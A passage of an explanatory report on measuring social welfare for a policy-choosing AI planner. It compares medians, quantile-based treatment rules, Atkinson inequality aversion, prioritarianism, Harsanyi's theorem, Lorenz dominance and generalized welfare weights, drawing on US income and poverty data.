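Zimran (2018), in *Sample-Selection Bias and Height Trends in the Nineteenth-Century United States*, tried to correct for the bias. He linked soldiers to their childhood census records and estimated how likely different men were to enlist. He based the estimate partly on their county's vote for Abraham Lincoln in 1860, which he assumed would affect willingness to serve but not height. Without the correction, average height fell by 1.29 inches between men born in 1832 and those born in 1860. With it, the fall was 0.64 inches. The critics were therefore right that selection distorts the trend, but about half of the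 decline remains after the correction.

Of the three historical cases, this is the clearest real fall in a part of typical welfare. A more equal distribution of income might have made the fall smaller, but a planner that looked only at income would not have detected it. The fall still counts as a loss even if families chose to buy less food when its price rose, because their children did not make that choice and nobody chose the diseases that spread in growing towns.

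Height would also make a poor objective. According to Komlos and A'Hearn, enslaved people escaped the general decline in height because slaveholders fed them enough to keep them productive. A planner that maximized average height would have counted this in slavery's favour.

### American output and the median household since 1999

Real GDP per person in the United States rose by roughly 40 percent between 1999 and 2024, while the Census Bureau's measure of real median household income rose by roughly 15 percent. For much of that time, the median was below its 1999 level. In 2012 it was 9 percent lower than in 1999, based on the price index the bureau then used, although GDP per person had grown by about 14 percent.

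Part of this gap has nothing to do with inequality, because the two figures measure different things:

- Statisticians adjust them with different price indices. The Census Bureau has since switched to an index that allows for shoppers moving to cheaper substitutes, which makes the median's growth look better.
- GDP per person divides by people, whereas the median is for households, and the average household has become slightly smaller.
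- The Census measure counts cash income before tax. It omits employers' payments for health insurance, as well as food assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. It also misses tax cuts and tax credits.

The last of these matters most for judging the fall up to 2012. The median household's cash income before tax fell, but taxes fell too and benefits grew. Including taxes and benefits makes the decline smaller and, on some estimates, turns it into a gain.

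Two teams of economists have tried to avoid such mismatches by dividing all national income among the population, with very different results. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimated in 2018 that average national income per adult rose by about 60 percent between 1980 and 2014, while the pre-tax income of the bottom half barely grew. After taxes and benefits, the bottom half gained about 20 percent. In a 2024 paper, Gerald Auten and David Splinter found that the top 1 percent's share of pre-tax income had risen much less than the first team had estimated, and that its share after taxes and benefits had changed little. They found that real incomes had grown in every income group.

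Both teams start from tax returns, which cover only about 60 percent of national income, so their estimates depend heavily on how they allocate the rest. A major part of the rest is income that people hide from the tax authorities. Piketty and his colleagues allocate most of it in proportion to reported income, so much of it goes to the top. Auten and Splinter use audit data to place more of it further down the income distribution. The teams also treat retirement income, family size and public services differently. Better data could settle some of these differences, but how to divide the value of defence or policing among households is partly a judgement about who benefits.

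Both sets of estimates show the bottom half gaining since 1980, but they disagree on whether it gained much more slowly than average or only somewhat more slowly. The difference matters a lot for an AI planner choosing tax policy, because the data it learns from could determine whether it treats growth as reaching most people.

### The dispute over a K-shaped economy

A similar argument has run through 2025 and 2026 about a "K-shaped" economy, in which the fortunes of richer and poorer households diverge like the two arms of the letter. In *Economic Prospects for the United States*, Papadimitriou, Yajima and Zezza (2026) trace the term to the recovery after the pandemic. They argue that it fits because pay has fallen further behind productivity, labour's share of national income has declined, and investment in AI has benefited shareholders by raising share prices.

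In December 2025 Jason Furman said he was less convinced of the K shape than others were, because wages had grown strongly (Rogelberg 2025, *Wages are actually growing faster than inflation*). He remarked that people want prices to be 25 percent lower but don't want their wages to be 25 percent lower too. Since 2019 wages had risen by 30 percent and prices by 26 percent, a real wage gain of about 3 percent in six years.

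That average does not show how the distribution of gains had changed. Wage growth for the lowest-paid quarter of workers had slowed from 7.5 percent in 2022 to about 3.5 percent, while wages for the highest-paid quarter were growing by 4.5 percent. With inflation at 2.7 percent, low-paid workers were still gaining on average. But Rogelberg also cites an estimate that pay had not kept up with inflation for 43 percent of workers over the previous year.

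Spending has diverged more clearly. In November 2025 the top third of households by income spent 4 percent more than a year earlier, and the bottom third less than 1 percent more. Unless those figures already allow for inflation, the bottom third was buying less. GlobeSt's *The Economy's Foggy Signals Worry a Former White House Economist* (2025) reports that Furman considered whether consumer spending might be holding up because poorer households were borrowing and richer ones were spending their stock market gains. It also cites a Moody's estimate that the top 10 percent of households account for nearly half of all consumer spending. Total consumption can therefore keep growing while most households cut back.

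The disagreement continued into 2026. Pringle (2026), in *Good news*, reported that Goldman Sachs considered talk of a K-shaped economy overblown so far but expected the divergence to be felt that year. In August, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent declared the K-shaped economy over, and Ramirez Uribe (2026), in *Bessent said the K-shaped economy 'is over.' Here's what financial experts say*, asked financial experts about the claim. An opinion article at Common Dreams responded to Bessent that the richest 1 percent of Americans held 29.2 percent of the nation's wealth in late 2025, while the bottom half held 5.3 percent.

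Much of this evidence is mutually consistent. Wealth can be very concentrated while low wages are rising, and a household can earn more than last year but spend less because its savings have run out. Even Papadimitriou and colleagues, who defend the K-shaped account, find that the second-poorest fifth of households has narrowed its spending gap with the national total since 2019. The average low-paid worker's wages were still rising at the end of 2025, but more slowly. A planner that tracked only total consumption would miss both this slowdown and the real losses of workers whose pay fell behind prices.

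## Maximizing the median

The median is the income of the middle household when households are ranked from poorest to richest. A planner that maximizes it would reject policy A, which raises mean income by a quarter but leaves the middle household $2,000 poorer.

### The case for the middle household

Extreme values hardly affect the median. If a clerk adds a zero to the richest household's income, the mean of the five incomes jumps from $40,000 to $220,000, while the median stays at $30,000.

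Maximizing the median also requires less knowledge about well-being. A planner that maximizes total well-being has to know how much less an extra dollar helps a rich household than a poor one, while a planner that maximizes the median only has to rank households by well-being. If well-being rises with income in the same way for every household, the household with the median income also has the median level of well-being. The median is easy to explain too, since half of households have more and half have less.

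In *The Median Is the Message*, Birdsall and Meyer (2014) propose adding median consumption or income per person, taken from household surveys, to the standard indicators of development. By national income per person, Angola was almost an upper-middle-income country, yet its median consumption was $1.40 a day. The Philippines had about half Angola's national income per person, but its median was about 70 percent higher than Angola's. They add that rich households underreport their income more than others do, which distorts the mean more than the median.

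Distribution explains only part of the contrast between Angola and the Philippines. National income also includes investment and oil revenue that may never reach a household, and Birdsall and Meyer concede that it is not directly comparable with a survey median. GDP per person accounts for 73 percent of the variation in survey medians across developing countries, so the median adds the most information where the two diverge. For example, at a GDP of about $6,000 per person, median consumption or income was just over $3 a day in China and just over $9 in Ukraine.

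Birdsall and Meyer also use the median to measure inequality. They divide the mean by the median, and the ratio is higher when income is concentrated above the middle. They call it a "good-enough" measure because it tracks the Gini coefficient fairly well across countries, though they note that it violates the transfer principle. The ratio can mislead about a single policy. Under policy B it falls from 1.33 to 1.17, which looks like a large drop in inequality, but the Gini coefficient rises slightly.

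### The median as a target

Policy B raises the median by 20 percent and cuts the lowest income by 20 percent. A planner that maximizes the median picks it anyway, because every household except the middle one has a welfare weight of zero. The planner would take the poorest household's entire $10,000 if this gave the middle household one more dollar.

If a planner has $200,000 to distribute among five households, the highest median it can reach is about $66,700. It does this by giving the two poorest households nothing and dividing the money equally among the other three. In a large population, the same approach would leave nearly half of all households with nothing.

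The median can rise without gains for the entire bottom half of the population, as it does under Policy B, although Birdsall and Meyer write that it reflects such gains by definition. Their claim is a reasonable approximation when growth raises most incomes together, and they recommend the median as a supplement to poverty rates, not a replacement. But a planner that searches through many policies can find ones that raise middle incomes without raising low incomes.

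### The change in the median and the median change

Suppose three people have incomes of 10, 20 and 30, and a policy changes these to 31, 19 and 29. The median rises from 20 to 29, though two of the three people lose income. The person who had 10 has overtaken the others, so the person who had 30 is now in the middle.

The change in the median is therefore +9. The median change is the middle value of the individual gains and losses (+21, −1 and −1), which is −1. The two can also differ in the other direction. If the incomes instead become 11, 12 and 31, the median falls by 8, though two of the three people gain.

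National statistics agencies usually report the change in the median. This change does not show whether most households gained, because households change rank in the distribution, and some form or dissolve during the year.

However, the median change is not always the better guide to policy. In the first example, the poorest person gains 21 and the others lose 1 each, which many people would consider an improvement. The median change shows whether most people gain, but not how much each person gains or how poor they were.

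### Deciding who gets a treatment

The same distinction matters in policy learning, which uses data to decide who should receive a treatment, such as a drug or a place on a training course. The usual method groups people with the same observed characteristics, such as age and education, and treats a group if its average outcome is better with the treatment. The planner can therefore end up treating a whole group because a few members gain a lot, even if most are worse off.

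Liu and Kennedy (2021), in *Median Optimal Treatment Regimes*, propose treating a group if its median outcome is higher with the treatment than without it. They score a policy by averaging the group medians. This rule agrees with the usual one, which compares mean outcomes, if the treatment's effect is large compared with the spread of outcomes within the group.

It might seem simpler to maximize the median of the whole population, but then the outcomes of one group can decide the treatment of another. Suppose a country has two equally large regions whose incomes follow bell curves. If m₁ and m₂ are the regional medians, and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations (a measure of spread), then

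national median = (s₂ × m₁ + s₁ × m₂) / (s₁ + s₂)

A training programme available only in the first region would raise that region's median from 20 to 22 and its standard deviation from 2 to 4. If the second region has a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, the programme lowers the national median from 16.7 to 16, because the wider spread in the first region gives more weight to the second region's low median. If the second region's median is 30 instead, the same programme raises the national median from 23.3 to 26. The planner would refuse the training in the first case and offer it in the second, although it affects the people who receive it in the same way.

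Liu and Kennedy's rule avoids this problem, but it still uses the change in a group's median, so it would approve the policy that turns 10, 20 and 30 into 31, 19 and 29.

In *Policy Learning with Distributional Welfare*, Cui and Han (2025) rank the members of a group by how much a treatment would help or harm them. The planner treats the group if the person at a chosen position in this ranking, τ, would not lose. At τ = 0.5, that person's change is the median, and the rule works like a majority vote in which everyone who would gain votes in favour. Cui and Han prove that, with no limit on who can be treated, the median rule also maximizes the share of people who do better under the decision made for them than under the alternative.

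A lower τ makes the planner more cautious. At τ = 0.25, at least three quarters of the group must gain. Cui and Han tested the method on data from a US job-training experiment and from a study of a diagnostic procedure for critically ill patients. Raising τ increased the number of people treated, as expected. Rules based on differences between the quantiles of the two outcome distributions did not show this pattern.

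This caution protects people who lose from a policy, whether they are rich or poor. Policy C takes 9 from the richest household, a larger loss than any household suffers under A or B. A very cautious planner of this kind would therefore rank C last, even though C helps the poorest most. Cui and Han suggest variants that focus on the people who would be worst off without the treatment, which could avoid this problem.

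A more basic difficulty is that nobody can observe the same person both with and without a programme. Suppose a large, well-run experiment finds incomes of 10, 20 and 30 in equal numbers without the programme, and 19, 29 and 31 with it. If everyone keeps their place in the order, 10 becomes 19, 20 becomes 29 and 30 becomes 31, so everyone gains. But the experiment would produce the same data if 10 became 31, 20 became 19 and 30 became 29, as in the earlier example, and two thirds of people lost.

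Cui and Han therefore calculate the range of median changes that fits the data, which in this example runs from −1 to +11. They then choose the decision with the smallest worst-case regret, the most the planner could lose by deciding wrongly. The planner could lose up to 1 by wrongly offering the programme and up to 11 by wrongly withholding it, so the planner offers it, even though it may leave most people worse off. Further assumptions can narrow the range, such as assuming that people who would do well without the programme also tend to do well with it. This is often plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it.

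### American incomes in 2025

Median household income in the United States was $87,460 in 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026). This was a record, and 2.6 percent more than in 2024 after inflation. It was only 2.5 percent above the 2019 figure, as Rugaber (2026) notes in *American incomes finally top pre-pandemic levels, fighting against inflation all the way*.

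Axios covered the same data under the headline *Household income hits record, but lower earners lose ground* (Contreras 2026). Income at the 10th percentile, which a tenth of households fall below, dropped slightly to about $20,010, but the change was too small to distinguish from sampling error. Low-income households lost ground relative to the middle, but this figure does not show that they became poorer.

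In 2025, income at the 90th percentile rose by 1.7 percent to $261,300, a smaller percentage increase than at the median. In 2024, it rose by 4.2 percent while the median and the 10th percentile did not change significantly, according to the Census Bureau's *Income in the United States* report for that year. A planner that maximizes the median would therefore rate 2025 as a much better year than 2024, although the 10th percentile barely moved in either.

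Poverty rates give a somewhat different picture of the bottom:

| Poverty measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Official | 10.7% | 10.2% |
| Supplemental | 13.0% | 13.1% |
| Supplemental, anchored | 13.0% | 12.6% |

The official poverty measure compares a family's pre-tax cash income with a threshold based on who is in the family, as Bijou and Shrider (2026) explain in *Poverty in the United States*. The supplemental measure also accounts for taxes, benefits such as food assistance, and medical and work expenses. Its thresholds rise when families' inflation-adjusted spending on basic needs rises. The anchored version leaves out the part of the 2025 increase that came from higher spending in earlier years.

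The left-leaning Center on Budget and Policy Priorities concludes from these figures, in *Official Poverty Measure and Anchored Supplemental Poverty Measure Show Poverty Rate Declined*, that the finances of lower-income families probably improved in 2025. That seems a fair reading, though the improvement was small. Inequality was still high. The Center reports in *Harmful 2025 Republican Reconciliation Law Left Millions of Children out of Child Tax Credit Expansion* (2026) that after-tax income at the 90th percentile was 10.01 times that at the 10th, the widest gap in the 17 years of data.

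Most of the 2025 data predate large cuts to food assistance and Medicaid. The Census Bureau's main income figures don't include either benefit, so a planner that maximizes median cash income could make such cuts without lowering its score, even if the middle household lost the benefits.

### Ways to repair the median

Several alternatives keep some of the median's simplicity while giving weight to more households. They lead to different choices among the three policies (amounts are in thousands of dollars):

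| Measure | Today | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 30 | 28 | 36 | 31 | B |
| Lowest, middle and highest incomes added together | 140 | 190 | 148 | 138 | A |
| Average income of the bottom 40 percent | 15 | 13.5 | 14 | 20 | C |
| Median growth minus mean growth, in percentage points | 0 | −32 | +15 | +3 | B |

Tracking several percentiles makes losses at the bottom visible, but the planner still needs a rule for weighing the percentiles against each other. With five households, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are the lowest, middle and highest incomes. Adding them in dollars favours A because the richest household gains so much. Adding their percentage changes favours C, which raises the lowest income by 60 percent. Both methods ignore households between the chosen percentiles. Weighting every percentile equally includes those households, but the result is the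 mean again. Giving more weight to the lower percentiles leads to the rank-based measures in the next section.

The average income of the bottom 40 percent includes the poorest directly, and the World Bank adopted its growth as a measure of "shared prosperity" in 2013. Unlike the median, it never falls after a transfer that the transfer principle favours. But it gives every dollar within the bottom 40 percent equal weight, so a planner maximizing it would take $1,000 from the poorest household to give the second-poorest $1,001. It also gives no weight to the middle household.

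Birdsall and Meyer propose a target that median consumption or income, after taxes and transfers, should grow faster than the mean. South Africa would have failed to meet it between 1993 and 2009, when the mean grew substantially and the median barely changed. In Mexico the two grew at similar rates between 1992 and 2010, while the Gini coefficient fell from 0.52 to 0.47. The target would not have captured most of that fall in inequality.

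The growth target has more serious problems as an objective. Policy B meets it by the widest margin, although it makes the poorest household poorer. A planner could also meet it by destroying half of the richest household's income, because that would lower the mean by 25 percent and leave the median unchanged.

Combining two of the measures works better here. If the planner maximizes the median but may not reduce the average income of the bottom 40 percent, it must reject A and B and picks C. But it could still take money from the poorest household, as long as the second-poorest gained at least as much.

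## Social welfare functions that respond to inequality

A measure that ignores some households gives a planner a reason to take money from them. The obvious remedy is to give every household a positive welfare weight that falls as its income rises. Such a function meets the Pareto condition and the transfer principle, but its designer must decide how fast the weight falls.

### Atkinson's family of functions

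The British economist Anthony Atkinson expressed that decision as a single number in 1970. (Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas in 1969, but Atkinson learned of them only after a journal had accepted his article, according to Aaberge et al. (2017).) His functions follow from two assumptions, which Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan (2017), in *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency*, set out for policymakers:

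- The social score is a sum in which each household contributes w(x), where x is its income. A household's weight therefore depends only on its own income.
- Only relative incomes matter. If every income doubles, the ranking of policies stays the same.

Let w′(x) be the welfare weight at income x. The second assumption requires the weight at $10,000 relative to $20,000 to equal the weight at $50,000 relative to $100,000. Only powers of income have this property, so up to a constant

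w′(x) = x^(−ε)

where ε is inequality aversion. Adding up these weights from dollar to dollar gives

w(x) = x^(1−ε) / (1−ε), or log x if ε = 1

A total in these units means little to most people, so Atkinson converted it into money. The equally distributed equivalent income (EDE) is the income which, if everyone had it, would give the same score as the actual distribution. Setting w(EDE) equal to the average of all the w(x) gives

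EDE = [(x₁^(1−ε) + … + xₙ^(1−ε)) / n]^(1/(1−ε))

At ε = 0 this is the mean. At ε = 1 it is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n incomes. As ε grows without limit, it approaches the lowest income, because that income comes to dominate the sum.

In plain terms, a dollar to someone with half the income counts 2 to the power ε times as much. That is 1.4 times at ε = 0.5, twice at ε = 1 and four times at ε = 2. The five households and three policies from the start of the report have these scores, in thousands of dollars:

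| ε | Today | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 40.0 | A |
| 0.5 | 34.7 | 39.4 | 36.0 | 36.4 | A |
| 1 | 29.9 | 31.1 | 30.2 | 33.3 | C |
| 2 | 22.9 | 21.5 | 21.2 | 28.8 | C |
| No limit | 10.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 | C |

As ε rises, the best policy switches from A to C between 0.7 and 0.8, and policy A becomes worse than doing nothing between 1.2 and 1.3. Policy B, which a planner maximizing the median would choose, is never best.

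The gap between the mean and the EDE also measures inequality. At ε = 1, today's distribution is as good as $29,900 for everyone, so someone with this ε would give up a quarter of all income to have the rest shared equally.

Both of Atkinson's assumptions are open to dispute. When every income doubles, the gap between rich and poor doubles too, and some people would call that an increase in inequality. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson’s Measure of Inequality*, notes that similar measures can use absolute differences instead. He adds that not everyone accepts the transfer principle. A transfer from the richest person to the second richest leaves both far above everybody else, and some would not say it reduces inequality.

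High values of ε also make the score very sensitive to the lowest recorded incomes. When ε is 1 or more, a single household with no income brings the score to zero. Gaspar and colleagues' EDE for the United States in 2015 falls from $14,404 at ε = 1.5 to $7,985 at ε = 2, while Sweden's falls only from $15,478 to $14,102. This is probably because the American survey includes some households with tiny recorded incomes, which are often due to errors or one bad year for a business.

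### The leaky bucket

Few people know their own ε. In 1975 the American economist Arthur Okun proposed a thought experiment that helps to find it. The richest 5 percent of American families had after-tax incomes averaging $45,000, and the poorest 20 percent averaged $5,000. A tax of $4,000 on each rich family could pay for a grant of $1,000 to each poor family, since there were four times as many poor families. But Okun supposed that the money is carried in a leaky bucket, so some of it is lost on the way. The leak stands for administrative costs and weaker incentives to work. Okun asked readers how large a leak they would accept, and told them their answer "cannot be right or wrong" (reprinted in The Incidental Economist's *Okun’s leaky-bucket experiment*).

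For a small transfer, the largest acceptable leak is

leak = 1 − (poor income / rich income)^ε

| ε | Largest leak if the rich household has twice the income | Largest leak if it has ten times the income |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 68% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 75% | 99% |

Okun would have accepted a leak of up to 60 percent. Gaspar and colleagues calculate that this implies an ε of about 0.43. A planner with that ε would choose policy A.

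With an ε of 2, moving money from the richest household in the example to the poorest is worthwhile even if 99 cents of every dollar is lost. The acceptable loss shrinks as a transfer gets larger, because the two incomes move closer together. If 60 percent is always lost, an ε of 0.43 is enough to justify Okun's tax of $4,000. At the same rate of loss, equalizing the incomes of one family on $45,000 and one on $5,000 would leave both with about $16,400 and would require an ε of about 0.85.

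The thought experiment covers only the loss at the time of the transfer. It leaves out any later effect on growth, which could be negative if people invest less or positive if poor families can keep their children in school.

The choice of inequality aversion, ε, can change how countries rank and whether a policy counts as an improvement. Gaspar and colleagues put mean income in 2015 at $24,128 in the United States and $18,495 in Sweden. The United States still has the higher equally distributed equivalent (EDE) income at ε = 0.5, but Sweden's is higher at ε = 1.5. Gaspar and colleagues also simulated a universal basic income in the United States costing 1 percent of GDP. It raises EDE income only if ε is above 1.4 when funded by an income tax, or above 2.4 when funded by a value-added tax.

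### Weights by rank, Nash welfare and maximin

Atkinson's weights depend on how much a household has, but some other functions weight households by their rank. Amartya Sen proposed multiplying mean income by one minus the Gini coefficient, which gives 24.0 for today, 25.0 for A, 24.9 for B and 26.9 for C. With five households, this is the same as weighting their incomes 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, from poorest to richest, and dividing the sum by 25. Creedy complains that public debate uses the Gini coefficient constantly but almost never mentions the value judgement in these weights.

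Under Sen's function, a dollar to the poorest household counts nine times as much as a dollar to the richest, whether the richest has $100,000 or $100 million. Moving $1,000 from the richest household to the second-richest raises the score as much as moving $1,000 from the second-poorest to the poorest. Atkinson's functions with an ε of 0.5 or more rise more after the transfer to the poorest household.

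A generalized Gini function also weights incomes by rank, but lets the designer choose any positive weights that fall from the poorest to the richest. With weights of 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, policy A scores higher than policy C. Almost equal weights give nearly the same result as using the mean, while putting almost all the weight on the poorest gives nearly the same result as using the lowest income.

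Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, use a generalized Gini function to steer an already trained agent. This function gives a gain more weight if it goes to someone who has received little so far, so the agent has to keep track of what each person has already received. It would not need to do this if the reward simply added up everyone's gains, because each action could then be scored separately.

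Nash welfare multiplies everyone's utilities together. Applied to incomes, it ranks policies exactly as Atkinson's function does at ε = 1. Only percentage changes matter, so doubling one household's income makes up for halving another's. The earlier policy that left four households with nothing would score zero.

In *Optimal Voting*, Armstrong and Mattei (2026) use the same family of functions to judge voting rules, with a parameter p that equals 1 − ε. They assume that voters rank the options but that nobody sees how strongly they feel. The best rule then depends on p. It chooses the option that the fewest voters rank last if only the unhappiest voter matters, and the option that the most voters rank first if only the happiest voter matters.

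Maximin judges a society by its worst-off member, so it picks policy C. It is usually associated with the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should work "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged" (quoted in *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*). Rawls meant this principle for a society's basic institutions and a broad list of goods, including opportunities and the bases of self-respect, not for one household's income under one tax schedule.

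Maximin ranks outcomes only by the lowest income. A common fix, leximin, compares the second-lowest incomes if the lowest are equal, the third-lowest if those are also equal, and so on. It meets both the Pareto condition and the transfer principle. But it still ranks a policy as worse if it takes one dollar from the poorest household, however much the other households gain.

### Two reasons to give the poor more weight

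Someone can choose a positive ε for two different reasons. A utilitarian wants the largest total well-being, and may think that an extra dollar adds less to the well-being of a rich person than to that of a poor one. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, adding it up across people gives ε = 1 without any special concern for the poor.

Prioritarians think an improvement in well-being itself matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. The philosopher Derek Parfit set out this view in a 1991 lecture, and Matthew Adler has developed it into a method for policy analysis.

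Utilitarians and prioritarians disagree when a person is badly off for reasons other than money. Suppose $1,000 would raise a healthy person's well-being from 60 to 63, or a chronically ill person's from 20 to 22. A utilitarian gives the money to the healthy person, who gains more. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of well-being gives it to the ill person, because the sum then rises by 0.22 instead of 0.19.

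Both reasons can contribute to the same ε. Let η (eta) describe how fast the benefit of money falls as income rises, and γ (gamma) how much priority the worse off get in well-being. If both follow Atkinson's formula and η is below 1, then

ε = η + γ × (1 − η)

A utilitarian with η = 0.5 has an ε of 0.5 and chooses policy A. A prioritarian who also sets η at 0.5, but sets γ at 0.6, has an ε of 0.8 and chooses C. A second utilitarian, who believes that η is 0.8, also chooses C. Evidence about how money affects people's lives could change the second utilitarian's mind, but it could not settle the disagreement between the first utilitarian and the prioritarian.

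Prioritarianism also needs a better measure of well-being than utilitarianism does, because someone has to decide what level counts as zero. In a fixed population, adding 100 to everyone's well-being would not change a utilitarian's choice, but it would change the prioritarian's choice in the example, because the gap between 120 and 160 is proportionally much smaller than the gap between 20 and 60.

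### The levelling-down objection

Strict egalitarians think it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. Parfit pointed out that, on this view, blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, although it would help nobody. Critics call this levelling down, and many find it absurd to see anything good in it.

The egalitarian philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that blinding the sighted would be better in one respect, because it would make people more equal, but he thinks it would still be terrible overall because equality is only one value among several. He also questions the objection's assumption that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. For example, many people think it is bad if the wicked prosper, even when punishing them would benefit nobody.

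Prioritarians avoid the problem in another way. They care about how badly off each person is, not how that person compares with others, so someone at a well-being of 20 would have the same claim to help if nobody else existed. They therefore see only a loss in taking something from the better off without benefiting anyone.

The formulas do not show clearly whether a planner is egalitarian or prioritarian, and people holding either view would build the same one. Suppose the richest household's income falls from 100 to 40 and nothing else changes. At ε = 1 the EDE falls from 29.9 to 24.9, so no planner using this function would choose the change. The EDE also equals the mean multiplied by one minus Atkinson's measure of inequality, and that measure falls from 0.25 to 0.11. An egalitarian can describe this as a real improvement outweighed by the fall in mean income, whereas a prioritarian can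 say that the measure of inequality is only a by-product of the arithmetic.

In rank-based functions, a household's weight depends on how many others are poorer, so the income of a third household can decide between two policies that differ only in what they do for two others. Egalitarians may welcome this because they care about comparisons between people, but a prioritarian would object that the choice doesn't affect the third household.

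### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that remains a central argument against giving priority to the worse off. It concerns policies with uncertain results, and makes three assumptions:

1. Each person ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.
2. Society ranks gambles by expected utility too.
3. If everyone prefers one gamble to another, or everyone is indifferent, then so is society.

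The social score must therefore be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Treating people equally makes the weights equal, and the result looks like utilitarianism.

A prioritarian can reject a policy that everyone prefers. Suppose one policy gives everyone a well-being of 49.5 for certain, while another gives everyone either 36 or 64 depending on a single coin toss, an average of 50. If people care only about their expected well-being, they all prefer the coin toss. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of well-being scores the certain policy at 7.04 per person and the coin toss at 7 (the average of 6 and 8), and so chooses the certain policy. Unequal outcomes cannot be the reason for this choice, because everyone is equally well off whichever way the coin lands.

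Prioritarians can reply, as Sen and John Weymark argued, that Harsanyi's utilities only describe how people choose between gambles and may not measure well-being. If people are cautious, their utility might be the square root of their well-being, and adding up these utilities would then give priority to the worse off. Harsanyi's defenders answer that the risks people would take for a benefit are the best available measure of how much it is worth to them. Gaspar and colleagues side with the critics in warning against using estimates of risk aversion as values of ε, even though Atkinson's formula has the same form as a standard formula for risk aversion.

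Peter Diamond rejected the second assumption. Suppose two patients need the same kidney and would benefit equally. Tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright, but a society that ranks gambles by expected utility must be indifferent between the two, since one patient gets the kidney either way. Manski observes that democracies usually insist on equal outcomes for equals, though they accept equal chances instead for jury service, tax audits and draft lotteries.

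A prioritarian who wants to respect unanimous preferences can give priority to people whose expected well-being is lower. Adler instead gives priority to people whose final well-being is lower, and accepts that this will sometimes override a preference everyone shares. Designers of AI systems face the same choice. Siddique and colleagues apply the welfare function to each person's expected return, and argue that this is the way to guarantee fair treatment. But an agent that tossed a coin and gave everything to one of two people would score perfectly on this objective, even though every run would leave the other person with nothing.

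### Ranking policies without choosing ε

Sometimes one policy is better at every level of inequality aversion. Anthony Shorrocks gave a simple test for this in 1983, which compares running totals of household income, added from the poorest household to the richest. If one policy's running total is never lower than another's, and is higher at some point, the first policy has generalized Lorenz dominance over the second. Every function that favors higher incomes and meets the transfer principle then ranks the first policy higher.

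The last column below shows policy A followed by the tax from the discussion of output-first policy. That tax takes 16 from the richest household and gives it to the three poorest.

| Total income of | Today | A | B | C | A with the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest household | 10 | 9 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Poorest two | 30 | 27 | 28 | 40 | 40 |
| Poorest three | 60 | 55 | 64 | 71 | 71 |
| Poorest four | 100 | 97 | 106 | 109 | 113 |
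| All five | 200 | 250 | 210 | 200 | 250 |

Policy C dominates doing nothing. The other five pairs among doing nothing, A, B and C cannot be ranked. C is ahead of A and B at every step except the last, where A and B have higher totals.

Policy A with the tax dominates all four, so anyone who cares about both higher incomes and less inequality should prefer it, if the government can collect the tax without much loss. A planner could use this test to discard inferior policies and look for combinations like this one before anyone debates the value of ε.

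The test also shows how much we assume by using Atkinson's formula. Suppose a welfare function gives equal weight to every dollar of income up to $104,000 and almost no weight to dollars above that. Its value rises when anyone's income rises and never falls when money is transferred from richer to poorer, yet it ranks policy B first, which no Atkinson function does at any ε. Reporting results for several values of ε therefore does not cover every reasonable view about inequality.

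The ordinary Lorenz curve can mislead a planner because it uses shares of income instead of amounts. In *Social Welfare Analysis of Income Distributions*, Bellù and Liberati (2005) give five people incomes of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. Cutting the highest income to 13 makes the shares more equal, so the new distribution dominates on the ordinary curve, although one person has lost and nobody has gained. The generalized Lorenz curve correctly ranks the change as a loss.

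Moore reports in *Ranking income distributions using the geometric mean and a related general measure* that generalized Lorenz dominance ranked about 82 to 84 percent of the pairs in two international data sets. Countries often differ so much in average income that the richer one's generalized Lorenz curve is higher at every point. Rival tax policies in one country usually produce more similar income distributions, so a planner should expect dominance to rank a smaller share of pairs. Survey data also contain sampling error, and Beach and Davidson (2025) provide statistical tests for whether apparent dominance is real.

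### Weights that depend on desert, rights or need

All of these functions use only information about how well off people are. Sen called this restriction "welfarism", and Manski quotes him as finding it very restrictive. The richest household in the example gets the same welfare weight whether it earned its money from a useful invention or stole it.

Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a distribution is just if it came about justly. Suppose a million people each choose to pay a little extra to see a basketball star play. The star ends up far richer than anyone else, but Nozick saw no injustice, because everyone paid freely. He argued that keeping incomes close to any preferred pattern would require constant interference with such choices. Critics reply that these choices take place within laws on property, inheritance and tax that also need a justification.

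Saez and Stantcheva (2013), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, try to bring such ideas into tax policy by starting with welfare weights instead of deriving them from a social welfare function. The weights may depend on almost anything people consider relevant to fairness. A small reform is desirable if it raises at least as much revenue and people's gains and losses, multiplied by their weights, add up to more than zero.

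Suppose taxes do not change how much people earn, and the government only redistributes. If the weights depend on disposable income alone, the best policy gives all five households $40,000. If they depend only on how much tax a household already pays, which Saez and Stantcheva call the libertarian case, the best policy leaves incomes as they are. One version that gives equal importance to disposable income and tax paid leads to a 50 percent tax with the revenue shared equally, which leaves the households with $25,000, $30,000, $35,000, $40,000 and $70,000.

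Need and desert can enter the weights in other ways. Saez and Stantcheva give extra weight to people from disadvantaged backgrounds, because reaching a given income probably took them more effort. They also consider giving no weight to people who would work if there were no benefits, and full weight to those who could not work. Respondents to their survey distinguished between these two groups, whereas a utilitarian planner treats them alike if they have the same well-being.

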